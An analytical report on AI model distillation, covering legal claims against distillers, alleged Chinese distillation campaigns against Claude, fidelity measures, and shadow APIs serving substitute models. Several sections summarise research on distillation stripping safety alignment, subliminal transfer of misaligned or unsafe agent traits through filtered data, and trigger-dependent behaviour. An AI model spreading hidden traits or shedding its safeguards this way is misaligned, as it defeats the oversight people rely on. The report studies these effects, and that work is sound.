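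Occasionally an owner permits distillation only if the developer discloses the source model. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 lets developers train other models on Llama's outputs, provided that the name of any such model they distribute begins with "Llama". A developer who conceals Llama's role in a distributed model therefore also loses the right to use Llama. But this condition was Meta's choice, and another owner could grant the same right without requiring a label.

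"Permission" can also refer to several things. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A Chinese laboratory that gets round this restriction lacks permission to use Claude at all, whether it wants training data or help with a spreadsheet. An American company with a valid account may have permission to use the model but not to train a competitor on its answers. Calling both breaches "unauthorised" hides that only the American company's necessarily involves distillation.

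Distillation may also lack the consent of people whose data it uses. Anthropic says that Xiaomi saved its own users' conversations and coding sessions and replayed them through Claude to produce training data, and that these included names, contact details and company information from hundreds of users. Anthropic thinks such practices probably breach privacy law and the laboratories' own terms of service. Even if Anthropic had licensed the distillation, it could not have consented on behalf of Xiaomi's users.

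### Contracts, trade secrets and computer fraud

Breach of contract is the most straightforward legal claim a teacher model's owner might bring against a distiller. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* notes that OpenAI's terms expressly restrict what customers may do with outputs. According to *Protecting Our Edge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, other claims are harder because American copyright law generally requires a human author, which a model's answer lacks, and because distillation reproduces what a model can do without copying its code or a patented process.

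But a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought exchanges with Claude from data vendors and trained on them, and that the vendors got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. The intermediaries may have broken Anthropic's terms. It is much less clear what claim Anthropic would have against a buyer that never accepted those terms, if copyright doesn't protect the text. The same problem arises with researchers who train on ChatGPT conversations that other people have posted online.

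Trade-secret law could in principle reach further, because it can apply to people who have signed nothing. In the United States, the owner must have made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, and the other side must have obtained it by improper means or wrongfully disclosed or used it. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that distillers were very unlikely to be liable, because anyone with an account can obtain a model's ordinary answers. He considers *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* the outer limit of the argument for liability. A federal appeals court let a claim proceed there over the mass scraping of life-insurance quotes from a public website, but the quotes came from a proprietary database, and the plaintiff also alleged that the defendants had copied software code.

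Mondaq sets out a theory more favourable to the owner, in which the secret is everything the model has learned rather than any one answer. On this theory, the owner has spent billions of dollars on that learning and lets customers use it only through a controlled service. Such a claim would be hard to prove. As the Center for Data Innovation points out, the outputs are not themselves trade secrets, so the owner would have to trace a technically complex path from particular outputs to the abilities of the finished student model.

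Sokhansanj wrote that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full non-public reasoning chains, but that there was no evidence of this happening. Two months later, Anthropic alleged that several laboratories had recovered reasoning that its service normally withholds or summarises. If Anthropic can prove this, it has a better argument than the one Sokhansanj dismissed, since it took measures to keep that material from customers. The false accounts would matter as well, because the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act counts misrepresentation, but not reverse engineering, as an improper means of obtaining a secret. A court might have to decide which of the two better describes a distillation campaign. No court has decided this yet. Sokhansanj mentions a suit that raised a trade-secret claim over jailbreaking, but the parties settled before a ruling on the merits.

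The answer also affects sanctions. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wants the U.S. government to consider action against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax under a 2022 law on foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from significant trade-secret theft. That law would not apply if distillation takes no trade secret.

Computer-fraud law concerns how the copier gained access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as covering access to restricted parts of a system, not the purpose for which someone uses legitimate access. Sokhansanj concludes that a customer who only breaks the terms of service is generally safe from liability under the Act, but someone who returns under a false identity after the provider cuts them off may not be. The Center for Data Innovation thinks violations are likely in campaigns with thousands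 of fraudulent accounts, but adds that prosecutors can rarely reach individuals in China.

All three bodies of law protect the teacher's owner. A customer who buys a mislabelled model would have to rely on consumer-protection or contract law, which mainly concerns what the seller said about the product, not how anyone obtained the training data.

### How investigators infer purpose

Nobody outside a laboratory can observe its intentions, so investigators work from its traffic. The U.S. House of Representatives bill on model theft, which Hansen was still urging Congress to pass in mid-November 2026, lists circumstances from which officials could infer that someone queried a model to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. They include the volume, structure and timing of the queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and a match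 with the other model's development timeline. The bill protects only owners who are "United States persons", so distilling a Chinese company's closed model against its terms would not be an extraction attack under the bill.

These circumstances closely resemble the evidence that Anthropic had given in February 2026 for its accusations against three laboratories. Of more than 16 million exchanges, it attributed over 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. As evidence of who was responsible, it cited request metadata that led to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

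Other evidence concerns the companies' purpose. DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. The campaign's timing also matched MiniMax's public product plans. Each observation alone has innocent explanations. A company that tests rivals' products will also send thousands of repetitive prompts and switch quickly to a new release. It has less reason to spread the tests over hundreds of accounts under false names, though a company barred from Claude by its location might do that just to get access. The evidence of identity is therefore easier to interpret than the evidence of purpose.

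The laboratories may sometimes have revealed their purpose directly. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs, and that Zhipu used Claude to filter its training data. A provider that can read a request for help with distillation code has to infer far less about the user's purpose.

Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese laboratories and gives totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the table also gives a daily average. For Alibaba and Moonshot, this average assumes that the count covers all of May, June and July.

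| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

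Anthropic gives no totals for SenseTime or MiniMax. It had already told U.S. senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two totals can't be added.

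An exchange is also not necessarily a training example. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu ran more than 3 million exchanges during ten days in June, mostly to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba used Claude for general research and engineering as well as for distillation. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of those exchanges. It is also somewhat uncertain who sent which requests, since some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

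The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a student model learned. Citing DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report, Sokhansanj suggested that distillation on that scale might be little more than what every AI company does, even though DeepSeek's models were among China's strongest. The September count for DeepSeek is about 80 times as large and covers only two weeks, which weakens his argument for models trained since then but not for earlier ones. But a small dataset can be valuable, and the Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 trained on fewer than 11,000 examples. Anthropic reports that distillation produced significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

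Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it competes with the companies it accuses, and its February announcement used the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported. It says it has high confidence in its attribution of the campaigns, but it has not published the account records that outsiders would need to check it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, concedes that the debate had until then rested on disclosures by the targeted companies, and that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory's work.

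The U.S. government has since made its own accusations. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory whose title refers to "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns". Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024. Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's report. This overlap supports Anthropic's account, but less strongly than two independent investigations would, because American AI companies and the government share information about these campaigns.

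China rejects the accusations. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns* reports that its embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander". TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* quotes the embassy as saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai responded that the White House memorandum is part of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models. That may be a fair reading of Washington's motives, but it doesn't show whether the laboratories ran the accounts.

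When DeepSeek published its R1 research in *Nature* in September 2025, it responded to an earlier accusation that it had distilled OpenAI's models. Its researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but they acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, which by then included text written by other AI systems. The reply came before the allegations about Claude and doesn't address them. But a model trained on such pages can learn from a rival's answers without anyone having chosen the rival as a teacher, asked its owner's permission, or tried to hide anything.

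## Can the resulting model's behaviour separate them?

Investigators can usually test the finished model as well as study the developer's traffic. They can measure how closely it matches the suspected teacher, whether it has the teacher's abilities or only sounds as if it does, and whether it has kept the teacher's safeguards. These tests show how well the copying worked, but they are a poor guide to whether anyone was honest about it.

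### Accuracy and fidelity

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues distinguished accuracy from fidelity in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019). For a question $x$ with correct answer $y$, a teacher $T$ and a student $S$, the two measures are:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr[S(x) = y], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr[S(x) = T(x)].$$

*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) explains that a fidelity test treats the teacher's answers as the correct ones. A copier who wants a cheap substitute for the teacher cares about accuracy and would rather not copy the teacher's mistakes. Fidelity matters more to someone who wants to study the teacher through the copy, as Wallace and colleagues did with Google's translation service.

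Suppose two models each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly. They agree on all 100 questions if they make the same ten mistakes, but on only 80 if their mistakes fall on different questions. Equal scores therefore don't show that one model copied the other. If two unrelated models made mistakes independently, they would agree on about 81 or 82 questions. Real models would probably agree on more, because they tend to fail on the same hard questions.

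Shared mistakes are better evidence, especially mistakes that other models don't make. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that distillation disproportionately passes on a teacher's wrong answers, increasingly so as training relies more on the teacher. In the same experiments, random controls often matched or beat the accuracy gains credited to the teacher, which casts doubt on accuracy as a sign of distillation.

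Low fidelity doesn't clear a developer either. Jagielski and colleagues found that a copy made by training can't match its target perfectly, because training involves randomness, some of it from how graphics processors calculate. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* cites a study in which a copier with all the target's training data and settings reached at most 93.4% fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues did reach 100% on their test samples, but by reconstructing the network directly instead of training a new one.

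### Telling the teacher from the student

Fidelity is easy to count when the answers are labels, but two long answers to the same prompt will almost never match word for word, even if one model wrote both. Hasan therefore uses a guessing game. A referee tosses a fair coin to choose the teacher or the student, without revealing the result. A judge sends up to $q$ prompts to the chosen model, reads the answers and guesses which model wrote them. If $b$ is the result of the toss and $b'$ is the guess, the judge's advantage is

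$$\mathrm{Adv} = \left|\Pr[b' = b] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

An advantage of 0 means the judge does no better than chance, and 0.5 means it is always right or always wrong, since reversing guesses that are all wrong makes them all right. Hasan calls a student behaviourally indistinguishable from its teacher, within a limit $\epsilon$, if no judge of a specified kind can get an advantage above $\epsilon$ with at most $q$ prompts and a fixed amount of computing. This indistinguishability is "bounded" because a different kind of judge, or one with more prompts, might still succeed.

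Hasan built 5,000 prompts in ten categories, including coding, summarising, contradictory instructions and safety-sensitive questions, and used 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The teachers were Qwen and Llama models with about 3 billion parameters, and the students were smaller models from the same families. Hasan fine-tuned the students with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, the Qwen student's score rose from 0.788 to 0.862 and the Llama student's from 0.814 to 0.874.

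Hasan then used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as a judge to pick out the Qwen teacher's answer. This test was easier than the game above because the judge saw the teacher's and the student's answers to the same prompt side by side. Such judges can favour an answer because of its position, so Hasan ran each comparison in both orders and kept only the prompts where the judge chose the same answer twice. On those prompts the judge was right 65.8% of the time before distillation and 58.1% afterwards, so its advantage over chance fell from 0.158 to 0.081.

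A judge that is right on 58.1% of answers has a small advantage over guessing, and that advantage grows when its verdicts on many answers are combined. If its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 answers will be right about 95% of the time, which raises the advantage from 0.081 to about 0.45 although the student hasn't changed. Formal statistical tests of a model's identity use the same effect. Hasan's judge would need about 190 prompts to produce 101 usable verdicts, because it was consistent on only 53.4% of prompts. Its errors would probably not be independent. A judge that mistakes the student's tidy formatting for the teacher's will do so repeatedly, and a larger sample won't correct that error.

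The result also depends on the judge. Hasan trained two small classifiers to recognise the Llama student's answers. After distillation, one was right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, and the other 54.5%. A report that a student is "indistinguishable" from its teacher therefore means little without details of the judge and the number of prompts.

A low advantage means that someone could pass the student off as the teacher for some time before a tester noticed, but it doesn't show whether anyone has tried. Most customers don't see the teacher's answer alongside the student's, so a much cruder student might be enough to mislead them.

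### Why imitation models impressed people in 2023

In early 2023, several groups announced cheap student models that seemed nearly as good as ChatGPT. The developers of one, Vicuna, estimated that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, and crowd workers' high ratings of the students' answers seemed to confirm it.

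The researchers then gave the students targeted tests, including Natural Questions, a collection of short factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31. They trained some students on a broad mixture of ChatGPT's conversations and others only on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test.

| LLaMA model | Before distillation | After broad training | After narrow training |
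|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The broad training made both models worse at factual questions. The narrow training closed 5 points of the 14-point gap between the smaller model and ChatGPT, and 7 points of the 11-point gap for the larger one. Copying one skill was evidently much easier than copying everything ChatGPT could do.

Measurements of style help explain the high ratings. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, the student did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% rate when ChatGPT answered the same prompt again. GPT-4 judged 57% of the original model's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 98% for both the student and ChatGPT.

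For example, the researchers asked how actor-critic, a machine-learning method, improves on an older one called REINFORCE. Like ChatGPT, the student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the researchers judged its answer completely inaccurate. When GPT-4 was asked to compare answers, its judgements followed much the same trends as those of the crowd workers.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from its initial training on huge amounts of text, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to express what it already knows. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers brought little improvement, while starting with a larger model brought steady gains. The researchers acknowledged that they had collected data in simple ways and that other training methods might do better.

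### What reasoning distillation has achieved since 2025

Students trained on reasoning traces have since done much better than that paper's title would suggest. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces outperformed QwQ-32B-Preview across reasoning benchmarks, although QwQ is a reasoning model more than twice its size. This partly supports Gudibande and colleagues' advice to begin with a better model, since Qwen2.5 was a much stronger starting point than the first LLaMA.

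Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested the six student models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 on arithmetic, logic and everyday causal reasoning. The students averaged 90.0%, against 85.7% for comparable Qwen and Llama models that weren't distilled from R1. R1 itself scored 97.2%. The best student, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, reached 96.4%, but the comparable Llama model already scored 95.3%, so most of the student's closeness to R1 didn't come from distillation. Distillation raised the smallest model's score far more, from 69.3% to 77.7%.

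The Chinese phrase *hán dān xué bù* refers to someone who tried to copy how people walked in the city of Handan and forgot how to walk normally. To test whether something similar had happened to the students, the researchers compared the length of each model's reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. R1 tended to write more on problems that took people longer, with an average correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.34 for the students and 0.53 for the comparable models. The students produced about as much reasoning as R1 overall, but distributed it differently across problems. Their pattern had a correlation of 0.32 with R1's, compared with 0.39 for the comparable models. That difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.09$), but there was no sign that distillation had brought the students' pattern closer to R1's.

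The students also used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the comparable models. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly describes students that gain strong reasoning but partly inherit their teacher's long, unnecessary traces. A student can therefore have real ability and answer correctly even if its reasoning resembles the teacher's mainly in length.

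### Whether safeguards survive

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer when another laboratory distils it without permission. The report adds that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic cites its own research for the second claim but doesn't publish the experiments.

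Part of the claim about safeguards is true almost by definition. Some of Claude's safeguards are separate from the model, such as classifiers that block requests and checks that lead Anthropic to ban an account, so a student trained on Claude's answers can't acquire them. It is less clear whether a student acquires the refusals and cautious habits that its teacher learned in training.

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested this with Meditron-7B, a medical model, as the teacher. They collected its answers to 48,000 harmless questions from public medical datasets and used 25,000 of them to train a LLaMA-3 8B student with LoRA, for about $12. They then gave the teacher, the student and the untuned LLaMA-3 model 50 harmful medical requests, and later 5,000 more that a language model had paraphrased from a smaller set. A safety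 classifier labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe answers, 50 requests | Failed to refuse, 50 requests | Unsafe answers, 5,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 66% | 14% | 48.9% |
| LLaMA-3 8B (untuned) | 46% | 78% | 47.7% |
| Student | 86% | 94% | 65.3% |

The student was less safe than either of the other models, and the results on the larger set of requests also suggest this. But Meditron was a poor test of whether good safeguards survive, since two-thirds of its answers were unsafe. Its two scores on the 50 requests are also hard to reconcile. If it refused all but 14% of them, then at least 52% of its answers counted as both refusals and unsafe.

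Jahan and Sun describe the student as a high-fidelity copy, but their own figures don't support this. On BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, the student scored 0.416 against its teacher, Meditron, while untuned LLaMA-3 scored 0.495. Their discussion section gives the student's similarity to its teacher as 0.541, but that figure is the student's similarity to untuned LLaMA-3. They also didn't train a comparison student on medical answers written by people, so we can't tell whether Meditron's answers caused the loss or whether any fine-tuning on harmless medical text would have done the same.

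By contrast, Gudibande and colleagues found that the students in *The False Promise* became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations, and learned to decline questionable requests much as ChatGPT did. The training data may explain the difference. Jahan and Sun deliberately used only answers to harmless questions, so their student had little chance to learn refusals. The public conversations with ChatGPT used in *The False Promise* would have contained some refusals.

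More data doesn't necessarily help, however. When Hasan increased the Qwen student's training set from 500 to 4,000 randomly chosen prompts, the similarity in meaning between the student's answers and the teacher's rose from 0.834 to 0.863, but their agreement about whether to refuse barely changed, from 86.1% to 87.6%.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, ran a better-controlled experiment. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of harm to people and another to avoid them. They then had both copies answer the same science and reasoning questions, and kept only the correct answers. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They trained smaller models, each on one copy's answers, and tested how often each student, acting as an agent for a business, would give up some of its objective to avoid a stated risk of harm.

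The students picked up their teachers' attitudes to risk. Granite-4.1-8B, a student from a different model family, avoided harm 51.5% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 28.1% after learning from the careless one. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 58.7% and 31.0%. But standard tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests showed no consistent difference between the students. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and almost disappeared when Granite was their student. Safeguards can therefore transfer in part, since a student can inherit a teacher's attitude to risk without inheriting its refusals.

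Missing safeguards are also weak evidence of misconduct. With permission from the teacher model's owner, a hospital could openly distil a medical model on ordinary clinical questions and still end up with a student that answers requests the teacher would refuse.

### Subliminal learning

Tang and Yen also looked for what in the training text had passed on the attitude. The two teachers would have chosen different next tokens at about 2% of positions. These were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather", and a person checking the data for dangerous content would have found nothing to remove. The gap in harm avoidance between Granite students was 9.5 points when they skipped those positions in training, compared with 26.1 points when they skipped the same number of other positions.

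Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger version of this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) telling it to love cats. They then ask it to continue lists of random numbers and discard every answer that contains anything else. A student trained on the remaining numbers becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, even though it never sees the instruction. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) lists misalignment among the traits that can pass from teacher to student in this way.

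Cloud and colleagues assume in their explanation that the teacher and student started from the same weights. Training the student to produce the teacher's numbers then moves its weights in roughly the direction that gave the teacher its preference, so the student acquires the preference too. They found no transfer between models with independent starting weights.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile artefact of the training method. They found that it depended on the size of the LoRA addition and on the system prompt, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. In one test, a Qwen student with a transferred preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

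However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and designs. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any comparison student, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and another family, OLMo, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

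The researchers also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. In Pythia, this kept 40% to 92% of the effect, so the frequencies alone carried much of the "hidden" message. In OLMo, it kept only 5% to 36%.

Filtered data can transmit more worrying traits than a fondness for animals. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe habits in student agents rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. In another, where the agents' commands actually ran, the rate was 20 points above a control, although results varied widely between training runs.

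Behaviour that depends on a rare trigger seems harder to pass on. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teachers that almost always refused when a trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, but students trained on the teachers' output probabilities could inherit substantially more.

Subliminal learning complicates attempts to identify a deceptive imitation. An odd trait that two models share may be a clue to common ancestry, but it isn't evidence of what the student's maker knew or intended. The maker may be unaware of the trait and may have described the model's origin accurately.

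### How much distillation adds to the threat

If dangerous abilities pass to student models more easily than caution does, distillation could endanger the public even when nobody lies about it. Sokhansanj accepts that this risk could justify stronger measures but argues that nobody yet knows how much distillation contributes to it. Distillation might greatly improve models near the frontier or mainly benefit smaller ones. He wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, to find out whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether open-weight models already available would help a malicious user just as much.

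Anthropic says in its September report that a student distilled from a frontier model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't say how much more the student helps than the best open-weight model available at the time. In Jahan and Sun's experiment, the untuned LLaMA-3 model already gave unsafe answers to 46% of the requests, and the student did so for 86%, so distillation can account for at most 40 percentage points. That increase is serious, but it measures willingness to answer, not whether the answers would help anyone cause harm.

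Hu and colleagues found that distillation raised the smallest student's score by 8.4 points and the largest's by 1.1, which fits the idea that it mostly benefits smaller models. But the largest had little room to improve on those tests, and the tasks were far easier than the work that worries governments. So Sokhansanj's case for studying the question first is still reasonable, though the scale of the recent campaigns makes the study more urgent than when he wrote.

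### Why closeness does not settle honesty

DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama student comes within a point of R1 on Hu and colleagues' tests, but DeepSeek named both of its sources, and an even closer match would not make that less honest. Jahan and Sun's student was less similar to Meditron on BERTScore than a model not trained on Meditron's answers, but it would still be a deceptive imitation if a company sold it to clinics as Meditron. The poor match would make the deception more harmful, because the clinics would be relying on safeguards and medical knowledge that the student might not have.

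Better training can make a false description of a model harder to catch, since a tester needs more prompts to tell a close copy from its teacher, but it can't make the description true. A provider could match a rival's answers perfectly by secretly forwarding its customers' requests to the rival's model, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing. The customers would still be wrong about which model they were using.

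## Who is told something false, and about what?

Deceptive imitation requires a false belief about a model's identity or origin, so the most direct way to look for it is to find the claim that produced the belief. We can then ask who made the claim, who relied on it, and whether it was true. Documented cases include resellers apparently selling models under more famous names, and two companies allegedly supplying a famous model under their own names.

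### Resellers that claim to offer official models

Unofficial resellers serve people in regions where AI companies don't sell access to their models, as well as students and small research groups who may find the official prices too high. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a service a shadow API if it offers proprietary models in regions the models' owners exclude, uses its own credentials instead of the customer's, and doesn't document where the answers come from. Services that disclose their routing, such as OpenRouter, don't meet this definition.

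The researchers started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. They found 92 projects that used a language model through an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same services, and repeated the search until it turned up no new ones. This gave them 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. The operators of 15 of the services did not clearly identify themselves.

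The researchers audited three of the 17 services, which they call A, E and H, between September and December 2025. They chose popular services that offered a wide range of models and tested eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as sold by one service). They fingerprinted each endpoint by sending it a set of questions and finding the known model whose answers were most similar. In the table, "weak match" means that the advertised model was the closest, but the endpoint's answers were unusually far from those of the official version.

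| Advertised model | Closest match at A | Closest match at E | Closest match at H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | as advertised | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | as advertised |
| GPT-5-mini | weak match | as advertised | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | as advertised |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | weak match | as advertised | as advertised |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | as advertised | as advertised | as advertised |
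| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | weak match | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | as advertised | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched the wrong model, and another three (12.5%) were weak matches. Some of the failures look like simple substitution. Service H charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B separately, it scored 42.93% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the official GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61%, so a customer who checked the service with those questions would probably have noticed nothing. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%.

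Other failures are harder to interpret. Four of the 11 endpoints matched a larger or newer model from the same family. For example, H's GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5. A dishonest seller has little reason to supply a more expensive model than the customer ordered, so the fingerprinting may have confused closely related models. The method wrongly flagged only 3% of the honest test endpoints that the researchers had set up themselves, and at that rate 24 endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average. But none of those honest test endpoints ran GPT-5-mini or GPT-4o-mini.

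The two GPT-5 endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, which a 9-billion-parameter model from 2024 could hardly do. The services may have switched models between tests, or the method may have detected a real difference but misidentified the replacement. A failed fingerprint check is therefore better evidence that an endpoint differs from the advertised model than evidence of which model it uses.

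### When the name may be right and the service is worse

Accuracy fell most at endpoints that matched the advertised model. On MedQA, a set of questions modeled on the US medical licensing exam, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's official API but about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. On a legal reasoning test, the shadow APIs scored 40 to 43 points lower.

One MedQA question concerned a patient in active labour with major bleeding who asked to leave a hospital that wasn't equipped for high-risk pregnancies. In all three runs, the official model correctly answered that the hospital should treat her and transfer her after a written request. All three services answered every time that the hospital should transfer her only if the benefits outweighed the risks.

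Zhang and colleagues suspect, but couldn't confirm, that the services used the real Gemini-2.5-flash and switched off or sharply reduced its reasoning to save money. The three services gave the same answers as the official API on 49.57% to 49.65% of the MedQA questions. These rates are so close that a common cause seems likely. The cause could be a shared supplier, or a setting that worked differently outside Google's own API.

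If the researchers are right, the services named the correct model but still misled customers, because shadow API providers claim to deliver the same output as the official API. This could harm a patient as much as substituting another model would. But it isn't deceptive imitation, because customers were misled about the model's settings, not its identity or origin. The fall from 84% to 37% would then be the wrong evidence to cite as proof of fake models.

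Paying more did not seem to protect customers. The researchers found no relationship between a service's price and how much accuracy it lost, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out.

### What a "deceptive model claim" is

The researchers use the term "deceptive model claim" when a service sells an endpoint under one model's name but the endpoint's fingerprint matches a different model. They state that the term does not establish the operator's intent, and that a fingerprint match is evidence, but not proof, of which model is being served. Calling something a deceptive model claim is therefore a weaker accusation than calling it deceptive imitation, which requires intent to mislead.

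The difference matters because the operator may also have been deceived. Eleven of the 17 services run on OneAPI, open-source software that combines access to many models and makes it easy to resell, or on a program derived from it. A reseller can buy what it believes is GPT-5 from another reseller and pass it on in good faith. Its customers would then have been deceived about the model by a supplier they had never heard of.

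A customer who is a researcher can pass the false belief on to readers. Someone who pays for GPT-5 will write "GPT-5" in a paper, although neither the researcher nor the reseller may have intended to mislead readers. For example, under one technique for getting around a model's safeguards, the official Gemini-2.5-flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90, but the models sold under that name through the shadow APIs scored about 0.67. A safety paper based on those services would have made Google's model look safer than it was.

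The audit shows that readers of papers like these 187 have no good way to know which model produced the results, but it does not show that any of the papers contains a wrong result. The researchers tested three services over a few months, did not repeat the papers' experiments, and could not tell which model a service had used at an earlier date.

### Claude's answers under other names

In September 2026 Anthropic described the opposite arrangement, in which customers asked for a less famous model and got Claude. It alleges that Moonshot forwarded some requests for its own model, Kimi, to Claude and showed users the answers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period, through false accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic says Moonshot also kept at least some of the exchanges to train its own models.

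Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek was more selective. It identified customers who were using its models through coding tools such as OpenCode or Anthropic's own Claude Code, and relayed requests from some of them to Claude Opus, according to Anthropic. A programmer who had set up Claude Code to run on DeepSeek's model might have been using Claude instead.

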